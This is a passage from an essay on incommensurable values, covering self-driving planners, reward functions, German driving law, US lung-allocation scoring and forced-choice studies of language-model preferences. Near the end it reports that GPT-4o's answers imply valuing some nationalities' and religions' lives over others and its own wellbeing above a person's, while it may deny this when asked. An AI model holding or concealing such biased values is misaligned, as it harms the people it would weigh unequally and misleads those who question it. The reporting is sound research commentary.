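B is in the same position as the trader's vase, which had worse average scores than a coin toss between the painting and the map. A car that took A half the time and C half the time would average 5.5 on both objectives, which is better than always taking B. This may be a good reason for the owner of a large fleet to give up B. But an average over many journeys doesn't show that a cyclist whom the car nearly hits today gains nothing from the room it gave somebody else yesterday.

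A planner that maximises the lowest score picks B. This rule is also a scoring function, because it gives each trajectory one number. It still relies on a comparison between the objectives, since it treats a 5 for safety as equal to a 5 for progress. If the engineers had used a progress scale with scores three times as high, the trajectories would score (9, 6), (5, 15) and (2, 27), and the rule would pick A.

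Whether a weighted sum can select B also depends on how engineers score safety and progress. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, warn that value need not rise in proportion to what a machine measures. A person's tenth car, for instance, is much less useful than the first. If extra safety and extra progress also matter less the more there is of them, engineers might add the square roots of the scores. A and C would then each total about 4.41 and B about 4.47, so B would have the highest total.

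### What the reward hypothesis requires

Engineers can also train a planner by reinforcement learning. The planner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single such number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

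Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take goals to be preferences between histories. A history is the sequence of everything a system observes and does, and the preferences also cover gambles between histories. They prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are those of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means that if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, means that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. It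 allows designers to build up the value of a history one step at a time:

value of a step followed by a history = reward for the step + γ × value of the history

Suppose one history is worth 10 and another 6, and the same step, with a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.5, comes before each. The longer histories are worth 7 and 5, so the difference between them halves from 4 to 2. Without the fifth axiom, designers could still define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the value of the whole history so far. But computing that reward could require a complete memory of the past.

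In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incommensurable options, because completeness rules out gaps like the trader's. They want designers to know what they lose by using a reward function and to consider other ways of describing goals, though they don't recommend giving up rewards.

This limits which preferences a reward can *represent*, but it matters less for what a reward can make a machine do. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that the hypothesis is true if the goal is simply to behave in one particular way, because designers can give a reward of +1 for each action that fits and −1 for any other. Engineers who thought that A, B and C were incommensurable and all acceptable could train a car to take B in this way. The car would behave acceptably, although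 its rewards would rank B above A and C.

Incommensurability is not the only source of trouble. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and they also examine goals that put a limit on one objective while maximising another. Suppose the rule is to make as much progress as possible while keeping average safety at 5 or more. C breaks the limit and B makes more progress than A, so B is the best of the three. But now compare two gambles:

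- An even chance of A or B averages 7 for safety and 3.5 for progress.
- An even chance of A or C averages 5.5 for safety and 5.5 for progress.

Both gambles meet the limit, and the second makes more progress. B was better than C, but mixing each with the same chance of A reverses the order, which violates independence. The rule also allows the car to get around the limit by choosing at random. If it takes A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7, it averages exactly 5 for safety and 6 for progress, which the rule ranks above B.

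The engineers could prevent this by applying the limit to every trajectory instead of to the average, but then any chance of C is unacceptable. B is better than A and A is better than C, yet no gamble between B and C is exactly as good as A, so the rule violates continuity. Therefore, no reward of Sutton's kind can exactly represent a rule as ordinary as "never go below this level of safety", even if people can rank every option.

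### What a planner has to rank

Multi-objective methods can score safety and progress separately. Suppose the planner also finds a trajectory D that scores (4, 4). B is better on both objectives, so the planner can discard D without using any weights. It can't discard A, B or C this way, so these three make up the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal options.

A car cannot follow three trajectories at once, so something else, such as a set of weights, the lowest-score rule, a random draw or a person, has to select one. Wang notes that engineers usually use the Pareto front early on to rule out bad options, not to choose the system's action.

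Engineers call finding this set a kind of optimisation, which is a broader use of the word than Sen's. If only safety and progress matter and nobody knows how to trade them off, every option on the front is maximal in Sen's sense, because no other option is better. A planner that picked one of the three at random would not have to rank A above or below C, or treat them as equal.

The second of the three claims set out at the start, that optimising requires a ranking, is therefore only partly true. A planner always has to select an option, because the car will end up somewhere even if the software does nothing. But it needs a complete ranking only if it selects by maximising one number or, like Sen's optimiser, has to find a best option in every set of options, and driving requires neither.

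Engineers still have good reasons to use a single number. A planner that chose at random between overtaking and staying behind at every time step might start to overtake, drop back and start again, and end up both slower and more dangerous than if it had kept to either plan. This is the trader's problem with the two swaps. A rule that took account of earlier choices could solve it in a similar way, but a fixed score is much simpler.

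Who should choose the score is a separate issue. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) argue that purely quantitative thresholds cannot settle such choices, and that developers should make them with the people their systems affect. They mention residents of Phoenix who objected to Waymo's driverless cars even though the company regularly published safety reports. The residents complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," and better weights would not have answered that complaint.

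### Equal, incommensurable or merely different

Wang argues that an AI system designed as an optimiser cannot recognise when options are incommensurable. He calls this the Identification Problem.

A planner that uses equal weights gives trajectories A and C the same score, so it treats them as equal. If A's safety score rises from 9 to 9.1, the planner chooses A over C. But if the two trajectories were incommensurable, such a small improvement should not settle the choice, and the planner cannot represent that possibility.

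Pareto methods avoid this mistake but don't identify incommensurable options either. In Wang's example, a shopper chooses between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal whether she is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. A Pareto front can contain two options even when the choice between them is easy. If the only trajectories were A at (9, 2) and one that brushed the cyclist's elbow at (0.5, 2.1), both would be Pareto-optimal, because the second is slightly faster.

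Another suggestion is that a trained system may have found a hard choice if it spreads its probabilities evenly, for example by choosing A half the time and C half the time. Wang replies that the probabilities could also be even because the options are equal or because the system lacks information.

It isn't obvious that a car needs to know the difference. Wang gives three reasons why the problem matters for AI systems in general:

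- **No correct weights.** Experts might agree about all the relevant values and be certain that no precise weighting of them is correct. A system that can use only precise weights could not adopt their view.
- **Misleading data.** Engineers often train systems on records of human choices. A driver who stays behind a cyclist may prefer to, may have picked at random, or may have thought about it and come to prefer it. The record looks the same in each case.
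- **Distrust.** We would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his decision easy, and we may feel the same about a machine that never finds anything hard.

The first two are good reasons not to mistake a planner's weights for a discovery about what people value. The third is weaker for a car. Wang accepts that people have for decades let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without expecting the programs to recognise hard choices. He also accepts that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and defeat its purpose.

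### An ensemble of weights

Wang's proposed solution builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when permissible rankings disagree about them. A system would have several scoring functions, each with different permissible weights, and would form a preference only when they all agreed. These would make up a small set of utility functions, like the set that described the trader. Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested whether it would work in practice.

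Suppose people agree that safety should have between 40% and 60% of the weight. The totals are:

| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 5 | 6.20 | C |
| 0.45 | 5.15 | 5 | 5.85 | C |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5 | 5.50 | A and C |
| 0.55 | 5.85 | 5 | 5.15 | A |
| 0.60 | 6.20 | 5 | 4.80 | A |

The five functions do not all rank A and C in the same order, so the planner can report that the choice between them is hard. If A's safety score rises to 9.5, all five rank the improved trajectory above the original A, but the first two still rank C above both. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test that a single weighting failed. A large enough improvement would make every function rank A above C, for example if A's progress score rose from 2 to 4.4.

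This also answers Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry about Chang's idea of parity. The improved A is better than A, though both are on a par with C, so parity is not transitive. They think a machine would therefore need huge datasets about pairs of options. The ensemble produces the same pattern from ordinary scores for each option, because every function in it is transitive and the gaps appear only where the functions disagree.

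B's status depends on how the ensemble is used. If each function is used only to pick the best trajectory, B is never picked and drops out, as the vase did under Levi's rule. If the functions are used to compare the trajectories in pairs, B is unranked against both of the others. The first function puts B above A and the last puts B above C, so B is maximal in Sen's sense. Wang describes the functions as producing "conflicting optimal choices", which suggests the first method, but the unanimity he wants for a preference fits the second just as well.

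The number of functions in an ensemble can matter too. If B scored (6, 6), it would come first at equal weights but not at 0.4 or 0.6. An ensemble with only those two weightings, the smallest kind Wang considers, would never rank B first.

A related technique, robust optimisation, also uses a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct and nobody knows which. It commonly picks the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores here are 4.8 for A, 5 for B and 4.8 for C, so it picks B. Wang's ensemble treats all the weightings in the same range as permissible and none as uniquely correct, so it reports a hard choice.

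The main limit of the ensemble is that it cannot be used to discover that A and C are incommensurable, because somebody has already decided which weights are permissible. If the engineers had allowed only weights from 0.52 to 0.6, every function would have ranked A first. The range also has sharp edges, which Broome would find as incredible here as in the comparison of careers. And the ensemble will count trivial differences as hard choices. It cannot rank (5, 5) against (5.01, 4.99), since the functions that give more weight to safety rank the second higher and those that give more weight to progress rank the first higher. A planner would need a further rule to ignore such cases.

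Once a system has identified a hard choice, it still has to respond, and it can ask a person or pick at random. People sometimes settle such choices by changing what they want, but Wang thinks that getting a system to do this is a harder problem that no known technology solves.

### Finding a better trajectory

Sometimes people escape a hard choice by noticing that one of the options can be carried out in several ways. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives each of them what they want.

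The planner could similarly find a better option. "Overtake" might mean passing the cyclist in the same lane or moving fully into the opposite one. If the road ahead is clear, the second manoeuvre might score (9.5, 9). It would then be safer than A, B and C and make at least as much progress as any of them, so the planner could select it without weights.

London and Mohseni first consider a chooser with only one value. They assume that the value she now gives an option equals the value she expects to give it after more thought, and that she thinks different ways of carrying it out may differ in value. Suppose she values overtaking at 6, then on reflection finds that it includes one manoeuvre worth 8 and another worth 4. She can now choose the better one instead of accepting the average. They prove that, under these assumptions, the expected gain from refining the best option in this way is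 always positive if thinking takes no time or other resources.

London and Mohseni then prove that when two values conflict, there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal an option at least as good as all the others on both values, and better on at least one. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because it requires the chooser to already give some probability to a range of outcomes in which such an option exists. They think this condition is mild, and they accept that refinement may add options without resolving the conflict. The theorem therefore gives people a reason to look for a better option but doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

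Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni show that when each refinement has a fixed cost and the gains shrink towards zero, one should continue only as long as the next expected gain covers the cost. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so its planner can't search for long. The officials in Kerala had much more time to find a way for children to work a little and still go to school. Finding a new option in either case would make it unnecessary to rank the original ones, but it wouldn't show that they could be ranked.

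### Regret that disappears

Regret in machine learning is only a shortfall in reward, unlike the lorry driver's agent-regret. Suppose a planner with equal weights takes B a hundred times when A is available. It loses 0.5 each time, so its total regret is 50. If it had always taken A, its regret would have been zero, even though each time it would have given up the 7 extra points of progress that C offered.

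This kind of regret is useful for training because it is measured in the same units as the reward. A system with less regret has collected more of the reward its designers specified. But for the same reason, it can't record a remainder. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by swerving into a cyclist, who breaks his arm. If swerving had the highest score, the planner's regret is zero, even though the cyclist still has a claim to an explanation and probably to compensation.

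The engineers could subtract points whenever the car hurts somebody. This might change which trajectory scores highest, but taking that trajectory would still carry zero regret, however large the penalty. They could also measure the shortfall on each objective separately, which would show that A fell 7 points short on progress. That shortfall is closer to Griffin's irreplaceability than to a remainder, because a passenger who arrives two minutes late has lost something but usually hasn't been wronged.

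A car company could still keep a list of the people its cars have harmed and what it owes them. Software could even write the first letter to the cyclist. But the list would have to be separate from the score, because its purpose is to record remainders.

### What German law allows a car to weigh

Germany has had a law on autonomous driving since July 2021. The government's bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

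1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives would damage different legally protected interests, it must take account of how important they are, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give them different weights according to personal characteristics.

The second condition resembles the town council's strict priority for lives over parkland. A car that has to hit either a pedestrian or a row of parked cars must hit the parked cars, however expensive they are. But the condition applies only when some harm is unavoidable. If avoiding every risk to life had strict priority in ordinary driving, no car could drive at all, since every journey carries a small risk of killing someone. The bill therefore leaves the trade-off between A, B and C mostly to the engineers.

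Under the third condition, for example, a planner may not count a child's life for more than a pensioner's, though engineers could easily write a cost function that did. London and Mohseni mention ethical theories, such as Kant's, on which people could put certain values on a common scale but would be wrong to do so. The German rule can be understood in the same way. Its wording does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save five, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic.

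Refusing to weigh lives by personal characteristics does not make them incommensurable. Suppose a car will hit one of two pedestrians, and the collision would have an 80% chance of killing the first or a 60% chance of killing the second. The first condition requires the system to reduce harm, which favours hitting the second. If the risks were equal, none of the three conditions would favour either person. A small difference in risk is therefore enough to settle the choice, so the rules seem to treat the two lives as equal. A cost function that gave every life the same weight could comply with the rule and still rank every trajectory.

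The bill also leaves some decisions to a person. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely or otherwise put itself in a state of minimal risk, and suggest possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor. For example, a lorry might be blocking the lane so that the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any that would endanger people. This works because a stationary car can wait for an answer. When a car is about to overtake a cyclist, there is no time to ask, so the people who set its weights have to make the choice in advance.

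## Donor lungs ranked by a score

Engineers set a car's weights in advance because nobody has time to choose on the road. A hospital that is short of a treatment usually has more time to decide who gets it, so people can judge each case or a formula can rank the patients. American medicine has tried both methods.

### Seven people in Seattle

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner devised a tube that could stay in a patient's arm. It allowed people whose kidneys had failed to have dialysis week after week, but far more of them needed it than the city's new kidney centre could treat. Doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and a committee chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

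The journalist Shana Alexander described the committee's work in *Life* magazine in 1962. The members considered only residents of Washington State and weighed factors including age, marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation and future potential. In one discussion, the surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of good character, and the labour leader thought a widow with three children would find it easier to remarry than one with six. The members served anonymously and were uneasy about having to decide who would live.

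In 1968 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained in a law review that the committee had judged people by its own middle-class values. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The surgeon would not have favoured Thoreau, who lived alone in the woods and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. The committee also had no fixed weights, so a rejected patient could not find out how much his income or his churchgoing had counted. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with kidney failure, and the need to choose between patients largely disappeared. More money can't increase the supply of donor lungs the way it can increase the supply of dialysis machines.

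### Points for a pair of lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing organs from dead donors in the United States. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the OPTN's 1995 rules allocated lungs mainly by waiting time. Later rules grouped patients by blood type and distance, then ranked them within each group by a medical score. Since 9 March 2023, the OPTN has used a single number, the lung composite allocation score, to rank everyone who is medically suitable for a given donor's lungs. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the next patient.

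The score runs from 0 to 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them on 7 May 2026:

| Factor | Points from 2023 | Points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
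| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains the arithmetic. Each patient gets a rating between 0% and 100% on every factor, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. The rating for survival after a transplant rises in a straight line, but the rating for urgency rises more and more steeply as death approaches:

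urgency rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant.

The score therefore contains exact exchange rates. A patient whose expected survival without a transplant falls from 60 days to 10 gains as many points as one whose expected survival *after* a transplant rises by about 620 days. A fall from 350 days to 300 gains only as many points as a rise of about 48 days. Joining the list before age 18 counts as much as four more years of expected survival after a transplant, and having once donated an organ counts as much as one more year.

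These rates came from human choices rather than from the study of lungs. OPTN (2021) explains that the network started with lungs partly because the old score already had formulas for urgency and survival. The two can conflict, since the sickest patients may not live longest after a transplant. To set the weights, analysts first used revealed preference, which infers weights from past rankings or choices. For example, if the old rules usually put a sick patient far away above a healthier one nearby, they implied a rate between urgency and distance, much as a highway agency's budget implies a price for a life. Valapour and colleagues report that several rounds of this analysis gave biology 15% of the score and patient access, which covers children and past donors, 20%. The final weight for patient access was 25%.

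They then simulated different weights for urgency, survival and distance, because the network's lung committee wanted to know how each would affect patients. In OPTN (2021), a presentation of the proposal, the network asked the public whether urgency should count the same as survival or twice as much, and whether 10% was the right weight for distance. It settled on equal weights for urgency and survival, and 10% for distance. The simulations could inform those decisions, but somebody still had to judge whether to favour the people closest to death or those who would live longest after a transplant.

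### Elena and George

Suppose two patients, Elena and George, earn the same points for everything except urgency, survival and distance. Without a transplant, Elena can expect to live for 100 of the next 365 days and George for 250. With a transplant, Elena can expect to live for 1,200 of the 1,826 days after it and George for 1,300. The donor hospital is 900 nautical miles from Elena's hospital and 100 from George's.

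The revision of May 2026 changed both the weight on distance and the scale that turns miles into a rating, so the table introduces the changes one at a time:

| Rules | Patient | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | Elena | 9.74 | 16.43 | 7.45 | **33.62** |
| | George | 1.83 | 17.80 | 8.84 | 28.47 |
| New distance scale, old weights | Elena | 9.74 | 16.43 | 3.50 | **29.67** |
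| | George | 1.83 | 17.80 | 8.80 | 28.43 |
| New distance scale, new weights | Elena | 9.20 | 15.52 | 5.25 | 29.97 |
| | George | 1.73 | 16.81 | 13.20 | **31.74** |

Elena is still ahead after the change of scale, but raising the weight on distance from 10% to 15% puts George first, even though neither patient's health has changed.

If the network had chosen the other option it described in 2021, which counted urgency twice as much as survival, Elena would be ahead by 27.9 points to 26.7, even with 15% of the weight on distance. Under Wang's ensemble method, someone who thinks both weightings are reasonable would have to call the choice between Elena and George a hard one. The official score cannot represent this. Tiny differences can also decide who comes first, because the higher score wins and the network's worked examples run to four decimal places.

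This precision is useful because donor lungs don't keep for long and the network needs an order that everyone will follow. But an order with Elena at the top could have been just as precise.

### Results and revisions

In the year before the change, surgeons performed 281 lung transplants for every 100 patient-years on the waiting list (100 patients waiting for a year, or 200 for six months). OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the rate rose to 327 the next year. Over the same period, the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17.

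These improvements are large, but comparing two years can't show how much of the change the score caused. SRTR, the national registry of transplant patients, describes the 3,375 adult transplants in 2024 as a record that continued an upward trend. With more lungs available, fewer people would have died waiting even under the old rules.

Women's access to transplants improved relative to men's after the scoring change. HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men* describes a study of 6,878 adults who joined the waiting list between March 2022 and March 2024. After adjustment for other differences, women received transplants at 0.68 times the rate of men before the change and 0.84 times afterwards. The points for height may have helped women, who are shorter on average, because small patients need small lungs.

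The first version of the score worked badly for people with blood type O. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, whereas patients of every other type can accept lungs from type O donors as well as from donors of their own type. The network revised the points for blood type in September 2023, barely six months after the score was introduced. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) concludes that type O patients and those with many antibodies are still at a disadvantage.

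The next revision was much more controversial. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network documented a rise in lungs going to people out of order, as the staff who place organs sometimes passed over names at the top of the list. The network's board thought staff would follow the order more often if the top names were closer together, so in November it voted to increase the weight on distance. It used an emergency procedure that allows a change before public comment.

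The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) opposes the change. It argues that lungs were being allocated out of order no more often by November 2025 than before the score existed, that the network's lung committee had voted unanimously to wait and see, and that the network didn't finish the modelling the committee had requested. Earlier simulations gave some reason for concern, because they predicted larger falls in waiting-list deaths when distance counted for less.

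Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports a study of 3,917 candidates at 61 hospitals. When researchers recalculated the candidates' rankings with the new weights, 23.9% of those in the top ten fell out of it. Patients who were hard to match, including those with type O blood, lost more ground than others. Elena's case is therefore not a one-off, but we can't tell from these results how many people will die. Someone who drops to eleventh may still receive lungs if doctors decline them for enough of the patients above her, and whoever replaces her in the top ten also needs a transplant.

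The new weights remain in force, but they lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently.

### What a trade-off curve can rule out

Wang describes work on livers by the operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, which is a good precedent for the modelling that the lung committee wanted. They used records of past patients to simulate hundreds of possible policies. One kind ranked every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, and the researchers varied the size of the penalty. For each version they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They plotted these results against one another as trade-off curves.

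Three invented policies illustrate what the curves can do:

| Policy | Deaths a year | Gap in access between the best and worst regions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 30 percentage points |
| Q | 1,520 | 15 percentage points |
| R | 1,530 | 20 percentage points |

R is worse than Q on both counts, so if nothing else matters, nobody has a good reason to choose it. P and Q are both Pareto-optimal. P saves 20 more people, while Q halves the advantage of living in the right place. The simulation can't determine whether halving that advantage is worth 20 lives, and Bertsimas and colleagues left such decisions to policymakers.

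The curves still help people make the choice that remains. Few people could say in the abstract how many deaths they would accept for a fairer map, but many could say whether they would accept 20 to halve the gap. They might also learn that halving the gap would mean 20 deaths and closing the rest would mean 300 more, in which case people with quite different values could agree to stop halfway.

A similar curve for lungs could have plotted waiting-list deaths against the number of lungs allocated out of order at weights of 10%, 12% and 15%. If a weight of 15% led to more deaths and no better compliance than 10%, the board could have rejected it without deciding how much compliance is worth. If it improved compliance but led to more deaths, the board would have known what trade-off it was making.

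### The patient who came second

When George gets the lungs, Elena hasn't waived or forfeited her claim to treatment. If claims like hers can survive a justified decision to treat someone else, hers does, and it leaves a moral remainder that her score the next morning doesn't reflect.

Elena keeps her place on the list, and her urgency points rise if she gets sicker. But a new patient in the same condition and at the same distance would get the same points, even if Elena had come second ten times, because the score counts neither time spent waiting nor previous disappointments. The 1995 rules did count waiting time, but there was a good reason to stop, since it favours people who are well enough to wait.

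A formula can take some past claims into account. The score gives points to people who once donated part of their own body, probably because others owe them something. The network could also give a point to anyone who had narrowly missed several offers. This would change who got the next pair of lungs, but it would not help people who died before another pair arrived. Their families might still want an explanation, and perhaps an apology from somebody who understood what had happened.

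It isn't obvious who that would be. George's surgeon accepted an offer for her own patient, and Elena's surgeon never received one, so neither of them chose George over Elena. The board chose the weights without knowing about either patient.

### Danaher's case for leaving it to a machine

Philosophers often worry about responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person is properly to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome these gaps. He thinks moral considerations often conflict in ways that nobody can perfectly balance, and that people cope with such choices in three ways, each with a drawback.

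People who face a tragic choice may persuade themselves that it wasn't tragic, as Agamemnon seems to on Nussbaum's reading, but then they deceive themselves. They may make the choice, accept responsibility and live with the psychological consequences. Or they may delegate it, as Seattle's doctors did, but that moves the burden to other people. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it. Danaher points out that this benefit depends on people accepting the gap in responsibility. If they always look for a programmer to hold responsible, they only move the burden to someone else.

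The argument is strongest if the burden does no good. Suppose a committee and a machine would choose the same patients, but the committee's members would lose sleep over it for years. Their suffering would save no one, and it might make them worse at their other work.

But sparing the surgeon agent-regret doesn't cancel Elena's claim. She can reasonably want somebody to give her the reasons for the decision, listen to her objections and correct any mistake, and nobody has to do this unless they are responsible for the decision.

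The lung score is also a poor example of the gap Danaher has in mind. People chose its weights and can change them, so the board is answerable for the ranking in a way that an individual surgeon isn't. The score relieves doctors at the bedside, but so would any rule that a committee wrote and a clerk applied. A real gap is more likely with a system that learned from data to rank patients in a way nobody could explain. Its designers might truthfully say that they hadn't decided how much distance should count. That system would offer the most relief and leave Elena with the least chance of an answer.

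### What distresses doctors and nurses

Danaher's argument also assumes that the burden on people comes from making tragic choices. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for the slightly different experience of knowing the right thing to do when institutional constraints make it almost impossible to do it.

In 2021 the British Medical Association surveyed doctors in the United Kingdom about moral distress. About 78% of the nearly 2,000 who replied said the term matched their experience at work. The true proportion could be much lower, because doctors chose whether to take part and those who had suffered most may have been the most likely to reply. A leading cause was a shortage of staff to treat everyone properly, which a formula for ranking patients would not have fixed.

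Ann Hamric and Leslie Blackhall (2007) found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of 196 nurses and 29 senior doctors who cared for dying patients in 14 intensive care units in Virginia. The nurses reported more moral distress, although the doctors usually had more say over treatment. Both groups were most distressed by feeling pressured to continue aggressive treatment that they thought was unwarranted.

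If distress comes from having no control, handing a decision to a machine could make it worse. A doctor who thinks Elena should have the lungs, but has to watch them go to George because the score gives distance a weight she considers mistaken, fits Jameton's definition exactly. But neither survey compared clinicians who chose between patients with clinicians who followed a ranking, and 29 doctors is a small sample. Some doctors would surely be relieved not to choose. During the pandemic, Robert Truog and colleagues recommended that hospitals use triage committees so that bedside staff would not have to decide who would lose a ventilator. The committee's members would then have the distress that Danaher hopes a machine could spare people.

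### A score that people can argue with

Defenders of the score can reply that the Seattle committee didn't answer to the people it turned down either. Its members were human, but anonymous, and they had no stated weights. The lung score gives no points for income, marriage or going to church, and two patients with the same measurements at the same hospital get the same total. Elena's doctors can work out her score from the published guide, see that she would rank first without the new distance rules, and object to those rules.

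The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that nearly 350 people used its website to comment on the new weights before the final days of the consultation. In the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two transplant doctors from Florida argue that the change will harm older patients with scarred lungs. The score already ranks these patients lower because they have fewer years to gain, and they may now also lose offers from distant hospitals. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wants the old weights back, but he also makes a more specific proposal than anyone could have made to the Seattle committee. If the board insists on 15% for distance, he says, it should take all five points from children's priority, which he thinks would still put children ahead of any adult.

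People also still judge some cases, because doctors who think the formula misjudges a patient can ask a review board for an exception. The number of registrations with at least one such request rose from 169 in the year before the score was introduced to 307 in the year after (OPTN, 2024). This may mean that the formula fits more patients badly, or only that doctors were learning to use a new system.

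A published score is fairer than the Seattle committee in some important respects and easier to challenge, but a challenge may still fail or come too late. The board changed the weights before hearing from the public and against the advice of its own specialists.

People also need to examine more than the weights. Under the original rules, Elena led George by 5.15 points. The new distance scale, which falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, cut that lead by 3.91 points before any weights changed. The increase in weight from 10% to 15% then moved George a further 3.01 points relative to Elena, which put him ahead. More than half of the shift therefore came from the new scale, which a patient who studied only the table of weights would have missed.

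## Language models that must answer A or B

Elena's doctors have a table they can use to look up how many points the lung score gives for a year of life or a mile of distance. Nobody has written one for a language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. If a model trades goods off at particular rates, researchers have to infer them from its answers. They usually ask it to choose between two outcomes, thousands of times, without letting it answer that neither is better.

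### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 23 models this way, all dating from 2023 and 2024. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. (To say that a model "prefers" something here means only that it picks it more often.)

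They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a utility. The utility varies at random around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

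A model that answered at random would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent values as they get larger.

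The researchers estimated exchange rates by asking about different quantities of each good and fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. If two goods have curves with the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is constant, and a rate of ten to one means the curves are 2.3a apart. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

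These rates are disturbing, but they are implied by GPT-4o's choices, as a highway agency's budget implies a price for a life. The model compared lives with lives only because the researchers gave it no other way to answer.

### What the format cannot record

Decisiveness is different from having complete preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. An agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would have complete preferences but never be decisive. An agent with no preferences could always choose whichever description came first in the alphabet. Its choices would be perfectly decisive and contain no cycles, and a utility function would fit them exactly.

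When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference under forced choice. They therefore averaged the results from both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then made better predictions. But a model with a preference gap might also always answer "A". The small-improvement argument suggests that slightly improving one outcome and asking again could distinguish a preference gap from indifference.

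Suppose the trader with the painting and the map had to answer such questions, and picked at random whenever she had no preference. A is the painting, B the map, and A-plus and B-plus are slightly better versions. If every outcome is equally noisy, the best-fitting utilities give these predictions:

| Choice | How often she picks the first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus or A | 100% | 75% |
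| B-plus or B | 100% | 75% |
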